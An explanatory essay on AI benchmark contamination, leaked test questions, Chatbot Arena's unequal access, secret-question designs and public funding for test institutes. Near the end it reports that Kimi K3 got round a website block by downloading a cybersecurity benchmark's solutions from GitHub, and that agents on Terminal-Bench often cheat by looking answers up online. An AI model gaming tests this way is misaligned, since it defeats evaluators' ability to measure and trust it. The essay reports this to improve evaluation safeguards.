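*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways benchmark questions can get into a model's training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's files, or it may copy blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Someone may put similar questions into a dataset for fine-tuning. A developer may also add the questions on purpose to get a better score. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves paraphrases in the data.

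Researchers can look for contamination without seeing the training data by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions. Truong and colleagues cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on a newly written equivalent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

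In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had helped create. The tasks are real bugs from public software projects, so the original fixes are on the web. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

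The test was also faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the checking software rejected any fix that didn't use a particular function name, which wasn't in the task description. A model that had memorized the original fix would use that name, so contamination helped most on the unfair tasks.

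### Models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). Researchers gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the test's next questions with the correct answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

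The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. By this strict rule, 96% of the questions in HumanEval, a programming test, counted as leaked for ERNIE and 9% for DeepSeek's model. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
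|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but the adjustment is harsh because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, where 80.1% of the questions had leaked, ERNIE scored 91.2%. Its adjusted score is 17.2% out of a possible 19.9%, so it correctly answered about 86% of the questions that hadn't leaked. By that measure, the leaked questions raised its score by about 5 points, but the adjustment lowers it by 74.

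That estimate could be too low, since ERNIE may also have trained on questions that it didn't recite. The leak is certain, but these figures don't show how good the model would be without it.

The evidence for models that have finished post-training is less direct. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included the four vocal ranges that the hidden checking software uses, although the task doesn't give them. When the model was solving tasks normally, its output included such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. These counts come from another AI model, and some of the rules may have been guesses, since choirs have fairly standard ranges.

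Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' index. If memorization had raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on it by 14 points, the model's index score would be 1.4 points too high. That is too small an error to change the general picture of how far open models trail closed ones.

### Does contamination change the rankings?

A government choosing between models needs to know which is better, so inflated scores do little harm if they rise equally for every model. To test this, Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first by their answers to the original questions and then by their answers to paraphrases. A model that has only memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases.

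The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. To check that the method could detect cheating, Xiao and Cheng also tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these fell 17 places on GSM8K when they switched to paraphrased questions. In a simulation, the rankings didn't change much until some models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points. In 95% of the real cases, the advantage was at most 3.5 points.

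Testing with paraphrased questions doesn't reveal contamination in a model that has trained on paraphrases, but Xiao and Cheng got a similar result with newly written questions. The greater weakness is that the models are old, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Rankings remain reliable when contamination is fairly even across models, but it was very uneven among the four base models in the November study. Older rankings are probably sound, but a buyer shouldn't assume the same of new ones.

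### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Secret questions avoid most of these leaks, but FrontierMath shows why people may not trust the results. Epoch AI announced this collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 model then scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that the public did not learn OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

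OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying, though Epoch AI could have told them that.

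Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, The Decoder reported.

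None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But a developer can gain from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores highest on it. OpenAI's competitors didn't have this opportunity, because Epoch AI can't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

Secrecy also made it harder to find FrontierMath's errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders could have caught few of these errors.

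Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the questions, though. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI reported how many of its tasks were faulty, and the errors in FrontierMath lasted about as long.

Epoch AI now has another benchmark that avoids part of the conflict, because its questions are public but had no known answers when it was released. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 math problems. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 for each.

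People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October. Later models may learn those solutions, so this benchmark will gradually become less valid too. The method also works only where software can check an answer that nobody knows in advance, so it can't test, for example, whether a model translates official letters well.

### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, constantly gets new questions from its visitors, so developers can't memorise the test in advance. They can still gain an advantage by getting more data and more attempts than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and found no private tests by academic laboratories.

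Closed models received 61.4% of Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth, while 41 fully open models shared 8.9%. A developer that runs its own API sees everything that visitors send to its models. If another company hosts the model, the developer can ask Arena for only 20% of that data. This rule puts universities and nonprofits at a disadvantage, since they often rely on other hosts.

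Arena data is useful for training. When Singh's team raised its share of a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair as to the size of the gain, but a developer that knows what Arena's visitors ask is still better prepared.

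Singh's team also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by submitting several versions and publishing only the best score.

The two sides disagree about how much testing several versions raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. Arena says they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money from AI developers.

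Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of April 2026, which adopt one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer sees private results |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, as long as Arena has capacity |
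| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to visitors according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every model that Arena has removed | Adopted |

Arena now also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This should remove most of the luck from the final score, but the early ranking may get more attention than the final one.

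### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues want benchmark makers to keep the questions, answers and marking rules secret, but to publish what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. Developers then can't train on the test, and outsiders can still judge whether it makes sense. The five cases they examine show how this works in practice:

| Test | Questions | What the public knows about the design | Main weakness |
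|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (university admissions) | Secret | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict grades | Pupils can't store and share every question, but AI developers can |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards agency | Secret, often even afterwards | Test rules, measures and detailed results | Few details of the specific tasks |
| SEAL, from the company Scale AI | Secret | General method and types of task | Scale AI also sells training data |
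| Chatbot Arena | New ones from visitors | Voting data and ranking formula | Some developers get more data and more attempts |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Mostly public | Nearly everything | Contamination |

Scale AI keeps its SEAL test questions secret, which can also hide a conflict of interest. The company may sell its customers training data that resembles the tests, and outsiders can't compare the two.

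NIST's face recognition tests are the best precedent for a public body running evaluations. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they haven't seen. NIST then publishes the results with an analysis of the errors, including whether they are more common for some demographic groups. It doesn't sell such software, so it has no commercial reason to favour a company.

But companies hand over their software to NIST, so the images can stay with NIST. An outsider testing a closed chatbot normally has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it and use it in training. To reduce this risk, Truong and colleagues suggest replacing the questions regularly, generating new ones automatically or limiting how often anyone uses them. Scale AI excludes some models that may already have been exposed to its questions.

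A tester can run an open-weight model on its own machine without revealing the questions to the model's developer. A public institute could therefore reuse secret questions many times on open-weight models, but it should assume that after the first test of a closed model, the developer has seen them.

One practical answer is to test all the models at about the same time, then publish the questions and write new ones. No developer could train on the questions before the test, and outsiders could check them for errors afterwards. Epoch AI's statistical method, which compares models tested on different benchmarks, could link one round to the next if enough models were tested in both. But someone would have to keep paying for new questions.

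### Why private producers spend too little

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present an economic model of this problem. A benchmark score depends on a model's real quality, plus two kinds of error:

score = quality + bias + noise / *B*

*B* is the benchmark's validity. Bias includes the effect of contamination. If the noise is typically 10 points and *B* is 2, the random error in a score is about 5 points. If *B* falls to 1, the error doubles to 10 points, and a 15-point lead goes from good evidence to weak evidence.

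Validity is a weighted sum of what each question contributes. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because then some pass and others fail. It contributes almost nothing once every model gets it right. Exposure also reduces the contribution, so a question that is 50% exposed counts for half as much. In this model of validity, keeping questions secret slows a benchmark's decline but can't stop it, because better models eventually answer even unseen questions correctly.

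Replacing old questions also becomes more expensive as models improve, since fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. Esposito and Zhang argue that private producers won't spend enough on this, for much the same reason that companies may release too few open models. Buyers, regulators and researchers benefit from a reliable test, but its producer earns only part of what the test is worth to them.

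The effect can be large. Suppose that spending *I* on a benchmark costs *I* and creates value of 20√*I*. Society gains most when another unit of spending adds exactly one unit of value:

10 / √*I* = 1, so *I* = 100

A producer that captures a fifth of the value earns only 4√*I*, so it stops much earlier:

2 / √*I* = 1, so *I* = 4

| Share of the value the producer captures | Spending | Value | Net gain to society |
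|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Half | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| All | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The government could pay the full 100 itself or subsidise the producer. If it paid 80% of the cost, each unit of spending would cost the producer only 0.2. The producer would then choose to spend 100, of which taxpayers would pay 80. The grant has to rise with the producer's spending, because a producer given 80 with no conditions would have no reason to spend more than 4 on the benchmark.

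These numbers only illustrate why spending may be too low. They can't be used to estimate any shortfall, because Esposito and Zhang don't know what share of the value real producers capture, which they list as a question for research. A company that sells subscriptions and private tests, as Artificial Analysis does, may capture much more than one that publishes everything.

The evidence that expert question writers are scarce also has limits. It comes from micro1, which supplies professionals to train and evaluate AI and so benefits if buyers believe that expert judgement is scarce. Its data covers more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that difficult evaluation work is expensive,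 but the data doesn't measure what a good benchmark costs, because it includes other kinds of training and evaluation work.

Esposito and Zhang recommend nearly the same policy as Truong and colleagues. They want to keep questions secret while they are in use, but publish who runs the benchmark, how they choose the question writers, how they test for contamination and when they retire old questions. They assume that publishing questions increases contamination and that publishing procedures improves accountability, so their model isn't evidence for either claim. The studies of leaked tests are better evidence for keeping questions secret.

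### Government test institutes

Esposito and Zhang want governments to set up or expand public institutes that write and maintain benchmarks, with legal protection from the companies they test. They compare these institutes to NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains measurement standards.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already tests models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

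The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure. Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

Running the tests is a fairly small part of the cost. At $300 per problem, one attempt at all 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős costs at most $20,400 per model. An institute also has to pay staff, commission new questions and test new models, often within days of their release. Obernolte also proposed removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

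The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software that other organisations can use to run their own tests. Sharing such software doesn't require sharing the test questions, but testers still have to protect the answers. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the security firm Frontier Security gave Kimi K3 a challenge built on Inspect and blocked most websites, but not GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model downloaded the benchmark's public files from there and read the solutions.

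Terminal-Bench, which is also public, reports that AI agents most often cheat on its test by looking up solutions online. An AI judge now checks every successful attempt. A public institute could reduce the problem by publishing its software and a few sample tasks, while storing the real answers where no model can reach them.

### Grants to independent groups

*Benchmarks Matter*, the ARC Prize Foundation's advice on the American AI Action Plan, proposes a US government office that would coordinate benchmarks, keep a collection of the most important ones and report regularly to policymakers. The foundation, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, also wants the government to support and work with independent groups, much as it funds research through NSF and the defence research agency DARPA.

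ARC Prize could expect to receive some of this money, but the proposal has advantages. Independent groups already have the expertise, and several would probably test a wider range of abilities than one institute. If one group's benchmark leaked or turned out to be full of errors, the others would still be useful.

Grants would also give groups like Epoch AI an alternative to money from the companies they test. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before its agreement with OpenAI. A public funder could have paid for FrontierMath on the condition that no developer saw the solutions and that the contributors knew who was paying. Without such conditions, a group could take a public grant and still sell a developer early access.

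### International work and the state's own interests

A shared international programme could spread the cost and test things that American companies neglect. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) points out that Western fairness tests often miss stereotypes about caste and religion in India. She wants countries to be able to design and check benchmarks that reflect their own languages, laws and social risks. She also calls for strong independent bodies to make the process more democratic.

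Secret questions are hard to share among many countries, because each new partner could leak them. Governments could instead share software, methods and results while keeping their own questions secret. An institute in India could then write questions about caste, and other countries could use its results without seeing the test. The British and American institutes have already worked more closely than this, when they jointly tested Kimi K3.

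Governments have a stake in the results. Deshmukh notes that the Trump administration treats AI as a race for global dominance, and that China wants its open models to reflect Chinese values. Under the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, would both promote American open models and compare them with foreign rivals. Officials could help their side without falsifying anything, by choosing tests that American models do well on or publishing some results sooner than others.

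The same conflict arises when a government pays for both a model and the benchmark that ranks it. A ministry that has spent millions on a national model won't want its own institute to report that a free Chinese model is better.

Legal independence would help, and so would rules that an institute can't change to suit the outcome. It could announce its tests and scoring method before it has any results, apply them to domestic and foreign models alike, and publish every score. NIST's reports on demographic bias show that a government agency can publish findings that embarrass domestic companies. Grants to outside groups need similar protection, because a funder that dislikes a result can decline to renew them. Long grants from several governments would weaken that threat, particularly if those governments didn't all want the same model to win.
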